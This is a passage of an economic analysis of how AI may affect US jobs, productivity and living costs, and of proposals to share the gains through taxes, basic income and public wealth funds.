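Company announcements that attribute layoffs to AI are a poor measure of what AI has done to employment. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, calls AI a convenient scapegoat. Fairlie and Wu quote his argument that AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs companies were cutting until December 2025. He invests in AI companies, but the tests of freelance work partly support him.

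When a company honestly attributes layoffs to AI, AI may already do the work, or managers may expect that it soon will. The company may also be cutting staff to help pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but has not replaced anyone.

Announcements can also miss job losses that AI does cause. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees leave every year. If AI lets the company manage without replacing them, it can shrink by a tenth in a year with no layoffs to announce. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found this kind of change among young workers.

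Official records are more useful, though they rarely list AI as a reason for job losses. In October 2026, about 3.2 million unemployed Americans had lost a job or finished a temporary one, roughly the same as in August. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite a study of benefit claims in California that found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. This could be an early exception to the pattern of employers reducing hiring rather than laying people off, but the evidence is suggestive and covers one state.

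Some technology leaders have been surprised by how few jobs AI has replaced. Fairlie and Wu note that Altman expected it to have displaced more by now.

### What lasting technological unemployment would look like

Young people suffer first in any weak job market because they are more likely than older workers to be looking for a job. A drop in hiring of young people could therefore mean either an ordinary slowdown or the start of a permanent decline in employment. Other measures should help distinguish the two.

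| Measure | Weak hiring market | Lasting technological unemployment | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Most keep their jobs | Many lose them too | Employment grew by about 10% at ages 35 to 49 |
| Hiring after interest rates fall | Recovers | Stays low in exposed jobs | The gap for young workers kept growing |
| Graduates who had a bad start | Catch up | Stay behind | They have partly caught up |
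| Long-term unemployment | Falls as hiring recovers | Keeps rising, or people give up looking | Little change in October, at 2.0 million |

Three of the four rows fit a weak hiring market better, and the second row is the main reason to worry. None of this evidence is conclusive, because experienced workers could lose their jobs next as AI improves.

The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 will be especially useful, because ageing and longer education affect it much less than the rate for all adults. A fall alone would not show that machines were replacing workers, since the rate also falls in recessions, when output falls or grows slowly. But if it fell for several years while output grew quickly and borrowing was cheap, machines would be a much more likely cause. Rainey quotes an economist who already describes an American economy that produces more with very slow job growth. A shrinking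 labour force could have the same effect, so this pattern means little until the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 falls.

Pay and vacancies could then show whether the technological unemployment was frictional or structural. If it were frictional, hospitals and builders would still have vacancies, and would raise pay to attract people who had lost office jobs but lacked the right skills. If it were structural, vacancies would become scarce in hospitals and construction too, and pay would fall as more people competed for the remaining work.

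Forecasters don't expect any of this in 2027. Carbonaro reports forecasts of average unemployment between about 4.1% and 4.5%, with employers adding 31,000 to 137,000 jobs a month. If hiring is at the low end of that range, unemployment could stay close to its present level while young people find it even harder to get a first job.

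## Whether output would become abundant

AI is not yet letting the same number of people produce far more, a gain that would make slow hiring easier to accept. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, American output per hour rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double.

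### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Some single quarters have shown faster growth. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, while businesses were investing heavily in AI. The Bureau later raised that figure to 5.2%. But growth fell to 1.8% in the next quarter, and Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives average growth of 2.1% for 2025. The rate was back up to 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, though only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

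Productivity growth has been steadier over the longer term. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average growth from 2.0% to 2.2% a year for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. Growth in the latest year, at 2.1%, was no faster. The Bureau revised the average because it lowered its estimate of hours worked; its estimate of output did not change. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, so the growth began before most businesses used generative AI.

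The official figures don't separate AI from other causes of productivity growth, or the use of AI from the building of data centres. Only the use of AI can make other goods plentiful, but a new data centre adds to GDP as soon as it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. Its imported chips don't add to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports.

Forecasts suggest that much of what AI has added to GDP so far comes from construction. 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg, reports that large banks expect US economic growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, mainly because growth in AI investment is passing its peak. In a survey described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession, although their most common answer for when it will start is 2029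 or later.

The largest cloud companies still plan to invest about $500 billion more than in 2026. This increase is roughly 1.5% of US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. They would have to raise their spending by another $500 billion to add as much to growth the year after.

### When machines make machines

Growth could be much faster if machines did all the work of producing more machines. Suppose an economy has $300 of equipment and buildings and produces $100 of output a year. It invests $25 and loses $15 to wear and tear, so its capital grows by $10, or 3.3%. If capital receives a third of income and the number of workers stays the same, output grows by only about 1.1%, because each addition of equipment raises a worker's output by less than the last. If machines did everything, 3.3% more machines would produce 3.3% more output, and this could continue year after year.

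At 3.3% a year, output would double in about 21 years, which is faster than now but not explosive. The cost of the machines matters more. If $100 of equipment could produce $100 of output a year, the same $25 of investment would exceed wear and tear by $20, and the economy would grow by 20% a year. Altman's robots that build other robots could therefore greatly speed up growth if they were quick and cheap to make, but not if each one cost as much as today's equipment.

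Machines that do research could make growth accelerate. A larger economy can run more research machines, and their discoveries improve all the other machines, which makes the economy larger still. Suppose output doubles in 20 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 37.5 years, output is 16 times its original level, compared with 3.7 times if it had kept doubling every 20 years. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic growth, and in theory it fits infinitely many doublings into 40 years. The acceleration would have to stop at some point, but perhaps not before the economy produced enough for everyone to be rich.

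*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which found that models can produce accelerating growth if AI automates both production and research. If some essential input is not automated, acceleration depends on whether the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### What could slow it down

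The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a model in which adding machines can raise output only up to a limit if machines and people do complementary tasks. People would then limit the output of the whole economy, as waiters can limit how many meals a restaurant serves, until machines could take over more of people's tasks.

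Some research tasks take time no matter how clever the researcher is. Suppose a new medicine takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI designed it instantly, patients would still wait eight years. A company could test 50 medicines at once, so many more would arrive each year after those eight years. But if the second medicine depends on what the first trial shows, the two trials take 16 years in total.

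EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate many experiments because it can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself. This could speed up work on batteries and fuel cells, but a battery test would still have to last long enough to show how the battery ages. Simulations could replace some of these tests if researchers had enough data to trust them.

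Energy and materials are harder to do without. If output rose a thousandfold and each unit needed 90% less energy than now, the economy would still use 100 times as much energy. More efficient machines would help, and AI might find better ways to generate power, but new power stations and chip factories would still have to be built. Economists who criticized Restrepo's model questioned how fast compute can grow, and their doubts apply here too.

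Regulation can delay the use of a technology that already works. A robot might build a block of flats in a month and then stand idle until the next block gets planning permission. Governments could speed up permits more easily than they could find more copper, so regulation is probably a weaker long-run limit than materials. But some rules, such as those on medical trials, exist because mistakes can kill people, and cleverer machines would not remove the need for all of them.

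### Why the estimates differ so much

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is Acemoglu's, from 2024. He expected AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. That is about 0.7% over ten years. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s added roughly 0.65 points a year.

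The method estimates the rise in output by multiplying the share of work AI takes over by the percentage saved on the cost of that work. If AI takes over 5% of the economy's work and does it 14% more cheaply, output rises by 0.7%. If it takes over 20% and halves the cost, output rises by 10%. The method can therefore produce a large estimate. Acemoglu's was small because he judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value or too hard for it to do reliably.

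Two other studies from 2024, one by Filippucci, Gal and Schief and one by Aghion and Bunel, gave larger estimates by making different assumptions about how widely businesses would use AI. Korinek modelled an economy after AGI. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, meaning growth far above anything in recent history. Karger and colleagues summarise all of them.

| Estimate | Effect on growth | Main assumption |
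|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points a year | AI affects few valuable tasks within ten years |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | +0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Sectors that use little AI hold back the rest |
| Aghion and Bunel | +0.5 to 1.3 points a year | Many tasks are worth automating, but AI does not produce ideas |
| Korinek | Productivity growth could exceed 18% a year | AGI has arrived |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | AI can replace most kinds of human labour |

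Most of these figures don't contradict each other, because they apply to machines with different abilities. Acemoglu's view of what AI can do reliably now looks too pessimistic, since AI can complete about two in five freelance projects. His forecast of the economic effect fits the data better, since productivity is growing no faster than its recent average, but this is weak evidence. Quarterly growth rates have varied between 1.8% and 5.2%, so we couldn't detect an extra 0.07 points a year, and might well miss half a point.

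### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of expectations with the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

Respondents gave their overall forecasts for the United States, then said what they would expect if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching today's human cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median answers for growth in 2045–2049 and for labour force participation in 2050. Participation, the share of adults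 who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in February 2026.

| Group | Growth expected | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation expected | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

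Even with rapid progress, the median respondent in every group expects most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the lost jobs in the economists' rapid-progress forecast to AI, and the rest of the fall in labour force participation to ageing and other trends. The economists' GDP forecast for 2050 is only 25% higher with rapid progress than without it. But there is considerable doubt around these medians. The economists' combined answers imply about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45% if progress is rapid.

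The economists expected modest growth mainly because new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption could explain a slow start in 2030, but it is a weaker explanation for growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, when machines would have been able to do most jobs for nearly 20 years. AI of this kind could also do much of the work of introducing AI, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Limits on energy, chips and construction seem a better reason to expect slow growth, but they would have to last a long time.

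The survey also closed before most of 2026's progress. AI has since become far better at freelance projects, so the economists' 14% now looks low. Updating it would change their growth forecasts less than we might expect, because respondents disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. An economist with median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s by one percentage point. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and people willing to spend eight hours on it may not be typical.

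Some people expect much more. Clark argued in October 2026 that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", though he called this outlandish. GDP was a little over $30 trillion in 2025, so this would require growth of 7% or 8% a year before adjusting for inflation. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The odds are about four to one against, implying a chance of around 20%. Anyone who expects Musk's abundance by 2036 should be willing to bet on such a rise at those odds.

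### Everyone in a penthouse

AI has already made some things cheaper. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* cites the journalist Timothy Lee, who found in 2023 that AI had lowered the price of translation and that people were buying more of it. Musk expects this to happen to nearly everything. But even if prices fall in general, as he predicts, they could still rise for things machines can't make more of.

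A user of the social network X asked Musk, "If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?" Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's, NDTV reported. Barchart dates the reply to 18 April.

"Several orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold increase, and more naturally a thousandfold. If output grew by 5.3% a year, as AI experts expect after rapid progress, it would take about 134 years to grow a thousandfold. To grow that much by 2036, it would have to double every year.

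Taken literally, the promise is impossible at any rate of growth. A 40-storey tower with four flats on each floor has 160 flats, four of them penthouses. A city could house a million households in 6,250 such towers, but it would need 250,000 to give each household a penthouse, and most of those penthouses would face other towers instead of an open view.

Musk may only have meant that everyone could have a flat as large and comfortable as today's penthouses. Robots could make that possible, because floors, kitchens and lifts are products of labour and materials. Cheap construction would also fit more homes onto popular land, where the rules allow tall buildings, but it couldn't put everyone near the same park or beach.

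People who buy a penthouse are also paying partly for status. Keynes called this kind of need relative, and no amount of output can satisfy it for everyone. The very rich still seem to care about status, which is some reason to doubt that people would care less about it if they were all comfortable.

Human attention is limited too. If 10,000 people each listen to music for two hours a day, they listen for 20,000 hours in total, however many songs exist. With ten times as many songs, the average song would get a tenth of the audience. Everyone can have an AI tutor, but not everyone can have a full-time human one, because each tutor would need one too. Abundance in Musk's sense would therefore make a good education cheap without making a particular teacher's time less scarce.

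### A household budget with nearly free goods

The figures in this example are invented. A household spends $4,000 a month, and then automation cuts the price of manufactured goods by 90%.

| | Before | Goods cost 90% less | Rent rises too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Food, energy and services | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Rent | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,950 |
| Total | $4,000 | $3,100 | $3,550 |

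Nearly free goods save the household $900 a month, or 22.5% of its spending. But its neighbours save money too, and if the number of homes in the area stays the same, households can use their savings to bid up rents. In the last column, half of the saving goes to landlords. If all of it did, rent would reach $2,400 and the household would be no better off, even though the economy was producing far more.

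If machines then made food, energy and services free as well, while rent stayed at its original $1,500 and manufactured goods at $100, the cost of living would have fallen by 60%. A household with no income still could not afford the remaining $1,600.

Rent might also fall in a post-work economy. Tenants in expensive cities pay partly for access to well-paid jobs, and people who didn't need a job could move to places where land is cheap and have robots build them a house. Many would stay for their friends and family, but a warm house would meet what Keynes called an absolute need even if it were far from an expensive city. Abundance seems achievable for needs like that if machines become cheap enough and energy supply keeps up with demand.

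The years before then could be harder. If half of a city's workers lost their jobs to AI, they would be competing for the same flats as neighbours who still had wages, and cheaper furniture would not help them much with the rent.

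## Who would receive the gains

People with no income cannot buy even very cheap goods. When a robot takes over a bricklayer's work, the money that used to be his wage goes partly to customers, as lower prices, and partly to whoever owns the robot, its software and the land it builds on. The bricklayer benefits from the lower prices when he buys something. He gets none of the owners' part unless he holds shares or the government taxes the owners and passes some of the money on to him.

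### Who owns shares and who pays tax

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines create more of the value, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots". Few people own much of anything comparable today. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares and mutual funds held by households, while the poorer half own about 1%. Any extra dividends on those holdings would be divided in roughly the same proportions. In 2022, 58% of families owned some shares, including through retirement accounts, but most of them owned far too little to live on.

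Governments can tax the owners who gain from automation, but they now rely heavily on taxing wages. In the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes supplied about a third of US federal revenue, individual income taxes about half, and corporate income tax only 9%. Wages are roughly two thirds of the income people report on their tax returns, so payroll taxes and income tax on wages together supply something like two thirds of federal revenue.

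In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) warns that because the US taxes labour more heavily than capital, a shift of income from workers to owners would leave the government with a shrinking share of a growing economy. Suppose a country earns $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40, and it taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. It collects $24. If output then doubles and workers' share falls to 20%, it collects $12 from wages and $24 from capital, or $36 in total. Revenue has risen by half, but it has fallen from 24% to 18% of national income, just when many more people need the government's help. In principle, the country could restore the old share by raising its tax on capital income to 22.5%.

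### What it would cost to pay everyone

A universal payment's share of national income is the payment per person divided by income per person. In 2025, American GDP was about $90,000 per person, with a population of 342 million. A payment of $16,000 a year is close to the official poverty line for someone living alone, so it can represent a universal basic income. Musk has never put a figure on his universal high income, so the $60,000 in the table is a guess at what a life of plenty might cost.

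| Yearly payment per person | Share of GDP now | Share if output per person doubled |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 18% | 9% |
| $60,000 | 67% | 33% |

Federal, state and local taxes in the United States total about a quarter of GDP. The basic payment would therefore require about 70% more tax today, unless it replaced some existing benefits or children received less. The high payment is unaffordable for now. It would take two thirds of GDP, and about another sixth goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, so very little would remain for schools, hospitals and new machines.

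If output doubled, the basic payment would be affordable by the standards of rich countries' current spending on benefits. At the 5.3% growth that AI experts expect after rapid progress, doubling would take a little over 13 years. But the payment's share of output would fall only if the payment stayed the same while the economy grew. If people came to expect a payment that kept up with average incomes, its share would stay at 18% or 67%.

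Some supporters of a basic income quote much lower costs. Karl Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* cites his research with Jack Rossbach, which found that a basic income just large enough to eliminate official poverty in the US would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. This figure is lower than 18% mainly because most people would return much of their payment in tax.

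Suppose ten people receive $16,000 each, which costs $160,000, and nine of them have wages. If the nine share the bill equally, each pays about $17,800 in tax and gets $16,000 back, a loss of about $1,800. The tenth person gains $16,000, so the net cost is a tenth of the total. Now suppose only one of the ten has any other income. She pays $160,000 in tax and gets $16,000 back, so the net cost rises to $144,000, or nine tenths of the total, even though the payment per person is the same. Low estimates like Widerquist's are therefore a fair guide to what a basic income would cost today, but not to what it would cost after most wages had disappeared.

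### What taxes on AI would raise

Taxing the companies that sell AI, the obvious candidates, would raise little compared with these sums. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's securities filing reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Together, that is $345 a year per American. Even all of both companies' revenue, including sales abroad, would pay for only about eight days of the basic payment. A 20% levy on sales would raise $69 a person each year. A tax on profits would raise nothing, since both companies were making operating losses.

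Their sales have grown very quickly, so these sums are a poor guide to the 2030s. Khosla, the investor who thinks abundance depends on politics, looks further ahead in *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), a June *Financial Times* article republished by the website Kritik Bakis. After 2030, he would put a 20% tax on the use of AI and on revenue from robots that replace workers. He expects it to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years. That implies $750 billion to $1 trillion of taxable sales, six to eight times the current combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic.

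Khosla would also tax capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares or property, at the same rates as wages. He estimates this would raise $400 billion a year, which looks optimistic. Investors owe the tax only when they sell, so a higher rate gives them a reason to keep their shares, and under current American law their heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherited.

Khosla thinks that by the late 2030s the government could have almost $1 trillion a year to share out if AI had disrupted enough jobs. Divided equally among everyone, that would be about $2,900 each per year. But he would first pay people who had lost work, and if there were 50 million, each could receive $20,000 a year. This takes far less money than paying everyone the same amount, though someone has to decide who lost a job because of AI, and a young person who never found a job could easily be left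 out.

The rest of Khosla's plan is less useful to people without jobs. He would refund the federal income tax of about 75 million Americans who earn less than $75,000. Lichtenberg reports that in March Khosla had suggested abolishing the tax for everyone earning under $100,000. By Khosla's figures the refund would average $1,000, but someone with no income pays no income tax and would get nothing back.

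OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, also suggests relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The paper considers taxes on automated labour as well.

A tax on automated labour is hard to design because the government has to decide what counts as automated labour. A supermarket's self-checkout does a cashier's work, but the same accounting program might replace one firm's bookkeeper and help another firm's bookkeeper take on more clients. Anthropic mentions taxing compute, revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. These are easier to measure, but a hospital would pay the same tax whether it used AI to help nurses or to replace them. If competition kept driving down the price of AI, most of the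 gains would go to the businesses and households that use it, and a tax on AI companies' sales would miss those gains. Ordinary taxes on profits and spending would reach more of them.

Altman's 2021 proposal, the American Equity Fund, had a much wider base. Hertz describes it as a yearly tax of 2.5% on large companies and private land, with the proceeds going to every adult. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. On those figures, the tax would have raised $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults, far more than any levy on AI companies alone could raise. Owners can't move land abroad to avoid the tax, and if rents rise as other things get cheaper, the tax would recover some of the landlords' gain.

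### What a public fund could pay

A government could become an owner itself instead of taxing owners every year. OpenAI's paper proposes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and would pay returns directly to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much bigger transfer. His Senate office announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that it would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and that a seven-person commission would represent the public.

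Alaska and Norway already run such schemes. Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund, which received its first deposit in 1996, is worth about $2 trillion. Norway does not pay residents a dividend from it, but the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year on public services.

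| Fund | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | More than $100,000 | $1,000 in 2025, and more goes to state services |
| Norway | About $350,000 | About $10,500, all through the state budget |
| Sanders's bill | About $20,500 | About $1,000 |
| 5% of OpenAI | About $125 | About $6 |

The last row shows an idea Altman has discussed with the Trump administration. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values 5% of OpenAI at $42.6 billion, and the table assumes a 5% return. OpenAI hopes other AI companies will give up similar stakes. If every company in Sanders's plan did so, the payment would still be only about $100 a year.

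A fund that returned 5% would need $320,000 per person to pay the basic $16,000, or about $109 trillion for the whole country. That is 16 times the fund Sanders proposes. Per person, it is nearly as much as Norway has saved from three decades of oil and investment returns. Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and has fewer than six million people. A public fund could add to people's incomes within a few years, but it could replace wages only if AI made the shares worth many times what they are now.

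Sanders's estimate also assumes that companies keep their present value after the government takes half the shares, and that they pay out 5% of that value in dividends. Few fast-growing technology companies pay close to that much. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would gradually lose the ownership it was created to hold.

Even a small fund is attractive because it would pay most when people needed it most. If AI takes over a large share of work and its makers keep much of the gain, their shares should become very valuable. If AI disappoints, the shares will be worth less, but people will still have wages. OpenAI's suggestion of also buying shares in businesses that use AI makes sense too, because those businesses may end up with more of the profit than the developers do.

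A stake also gives the government a reason to protect the company's profits. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have its own interest at stake when deciding whether to restrict one of the company's models. The offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware.

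### Support while jobs disappear

Taxes and funds on this scale would take years to set up. Anthropic's framework deals mostly with the period before they are in place and sorts its recommendations by how bad unemployment gets.

| Unemployment rate | What Anthropic recommends |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, top-up pay for people who move to worse-paid jobs, tax credits for companies that retrain staff |
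| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments for people who have used them up or never found a first job, rules to slow displacement |
| Above any past peak | Long-term income support with new taxes to fund it, and perhaps a basic income or a public wealth fund |

Anthropic describes the first two levels in fair detail and is open about weak evidence. American research on the top-up pay, known as wage insurance, is encouraging, but studies in Canada and Germany are less so. Only the third level resembles a post-work economy, and for that level Anthropic lists possibilities but says it is not ready to recommend any of them. It also admits that some measures from the earlier levels could do harm by then. A tax credit for keeping staff, for example, ties income more closely to having a job, but a country with too few jobs would need to loosen that link.

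The unemployment rate is a poor way to decide when to move from one level to the next, since it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, participation and the labour share as well, but the framework includes no guidance on what they should do if those measures worsen while unemployment stays at 5%.

In its paper, OpenAI suggests that benefits should rise automatically when measures of displacement by AI pass a set level, and fall again when conditions improve. Support would then not depend on Congress passing emergency laws in time. But economists disagree about how much of the fall in young people's hiring AI has caused, so companies and unions would probably argue over whether the level had been reached. The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 would be a simpler trigger, and people who have lost their income need support whatever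 the cause.

The paper also calls for trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay, one of its main recommendations according to The Decoder. An employer who cuts the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay raises hourly pay by 25%. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, expects most companies to offer four days' pay for a four-day week instead (*Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, 2026). He seems right unless employers are short of staff or the law requires full pay, and even a successful trial would not help people without jobs. Reich goes too far when he complains that Altman and Amodei have offered no answers on distribution, since both their companies had published proposals by then.

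OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Anthropic has committed $350 million, of which $200 million will pay for research and policy trials and $150 million for fellowships for people early in their careers. The total is about a dollar per American, enough to learn something about which policies work. Some critics quoted by Fortune (2026) suspect OpenAI's paper is cover for avoiding regulation. OpenAI's motives matter less than whether it supports an actual tax bill, which would cost it money.

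### Musk's cheques and inflation

In June 2026, Elon Musk wrote that it would be "better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) notes that he named no source of funding. Musk argues that the payments won't cause inflation because AI and robots will increase output faster than the money supply grows. This implies that the government could create at least some of the money instead of raising it in taxes.

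Economists often write the relation between money and prices as *M* × *V* = *P* × *Y*, where *M* is the amount of money, *V* is how often each dollar changes hands in a year, *P* is the price level and *Y* is real output. If *V* stays the same, prices are stable as long as money and output grow at the same rate. Musk's reasoning is therefore sound under that assumption, but his conclusion depends on how much money the cheques would add.

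Americans held about $22 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar accounts at the end of 2025. Paying everyone $16,000 a year with newly created money would cost about $5.5 trillion annually and increase the money supply by 25% in the first year. Output would have to grow by the same percentage that year to keep prices stable. For a payment of $60,000, output would have to nearly double. If output grew by 5.3%, the government could create about $3,400 per person without inflation, but only if banks, which normally create most new money through lending, created none.

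The government could create more money if prices were falling, because people delay spending when they expect goods to be cheaper next month, which lowers *V*. If robots caused the deflation that Musk predicts, creating some money would be a sensible response. But he can't rely on it every year. Widerquist calls the argument "wishful thinking" and expects the government would eventually have to tax richer people to reduce their spending.

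Paying people with new money also doesn't change how much of the economy's output everyone else has to leave for them. If people without wages are to buy 18% of that output, everyone else can buy only the other 82%. Taxes make this transfer openly. If the government creates the money instead and output can't keep up, prices rise and bank savings lose value, though savers never voted for that. Musk's version would work easily in an economy that produced a hundred times as much as today's, but so would a small tax.

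Khosla expects even larger gains from falling prices. Fortune (2026) quotes his guess that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or perhaps only $10,000, will buy more than $100,000 does today. If he is right, even modest payments would be generous. But prices might not fall for everything people need, as the example of the household that saved on furniture and then lost half the saving to its landlord shows.

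### Whether people without work could insist on a share

Each of these plans needs a government willing to take a large part of the economy's income from its owners every year. Workers have traditionally had some power to demand this because employers need them and can't ignore a strike. If machines did the work, a strike would hurt only the strikers. Governments would also depend less on taxing a well-paid, educated population.

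Noreena Hertz, a professor at University College London, doubts that AI's owners would share the gains voluntarily. She expects much of AI's value to be locked into concentrated shareholdings and inherited wealth before any serious scheme to share it arrives, and compares expecting AI's owners to fix this to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. She also objects that the leaders' proposals share out only the returns. The public would receive enough to live on but would have no say over the chips, models and platforms that produce the money, and whoever controlled them could later reduce the payments.

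In *AI*, his 2024 essay on dystopia and utopia, Khosla is more hopeful because he thinks capitalism and tax systems exist only with democracy's permission. If most voters were made worse off by AI, they could vote to change the rules, though he doesn't predict that they will. Fortune China (2026) points out that he leaves the outcome to elected officials and their willingness to deal with the inequality that pure capitalism could cause.

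Retired people are the best evidence that votes can be enough to secure an income. They do no paid work, so they can't strike, yet Social Security pays out about 5% of American GDP and politicians rarely dare to cut it. But retirees paid into the system while they worked, and the workers who now pay for them expect the same treatment later. A generation that had never worked could not argue that it had paid for its benefits.

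Qatar gives its citizens free healthcare and generous benefits, even though few of them are needed to produce the country's gas and none can vote the government out. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population and do most of the work, receive far less. This counts against the idea that people must be economically useful to receive a share of a country's wealth, but it also shows that non-citizens can be left out even when the country depends on their work.

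Alaska's voters have kept the dividend for more than 40 years, though most of them have long had no connection to oil. But since 2016 the amount has depended on each year's budget, and politicians have paid less than the original formula would have given because the state needed the money for other things.

In a June 2026 survey described by Fortune (2026), about seven in ten Americans thought the government should make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. People readily support taxes that someone else would pay, and they may change their minds when they hear the arguments against this one. But the broader idea of giving the public a share of AI has attracted politicians who agree on little else. Trump was exploring ways to do it, and Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

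Hertz's case seems strongest on timing. Voters could probably win a share of AI's gains while they still have wages, savings and jobs that employers need them to do. It would be riskier to wait until the owners had become much richer and everyone else had less to bargain with. Anthropic wants to open its investment accounts before unemployment rises for the simpler reason that they need time to grow.

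### What governments have done so far

By late 2026 the United States had taken a few small steps toward sharing the gains from automation, most of them for other reasons. The federal government had started investment accounts for children, with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 6% a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,850 by the time the child turned 18. The accounts can hold only index funds, which buy a broad range of shares, but Anthropic wants to let them hold stakes in AI companies too.

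In August 2025 the US government also took 9.9% of Intel by converting grants into shares, and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from China in exchange for export licences. These deals show that the government can quickly acquire a share of technology companies, but citizens receive no payment from them. Sanders's bill had not become law, and in July Axios described the talks about OpenAI's 5% as very preliminary.

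Many governments already have funds that could hold the money. Sixty-seven countries have sovereign wealth funds, according to Sanders's bill, and Texas and New Mexico have had their own for decades, mainly to pay for education. The systems for delivering payments are weaker. Many American states still run unemployment benefits on old computer systems that struggled during the pandemic, when some states took months to pay emergency extensions and governments made billions of dollars in improper payments.

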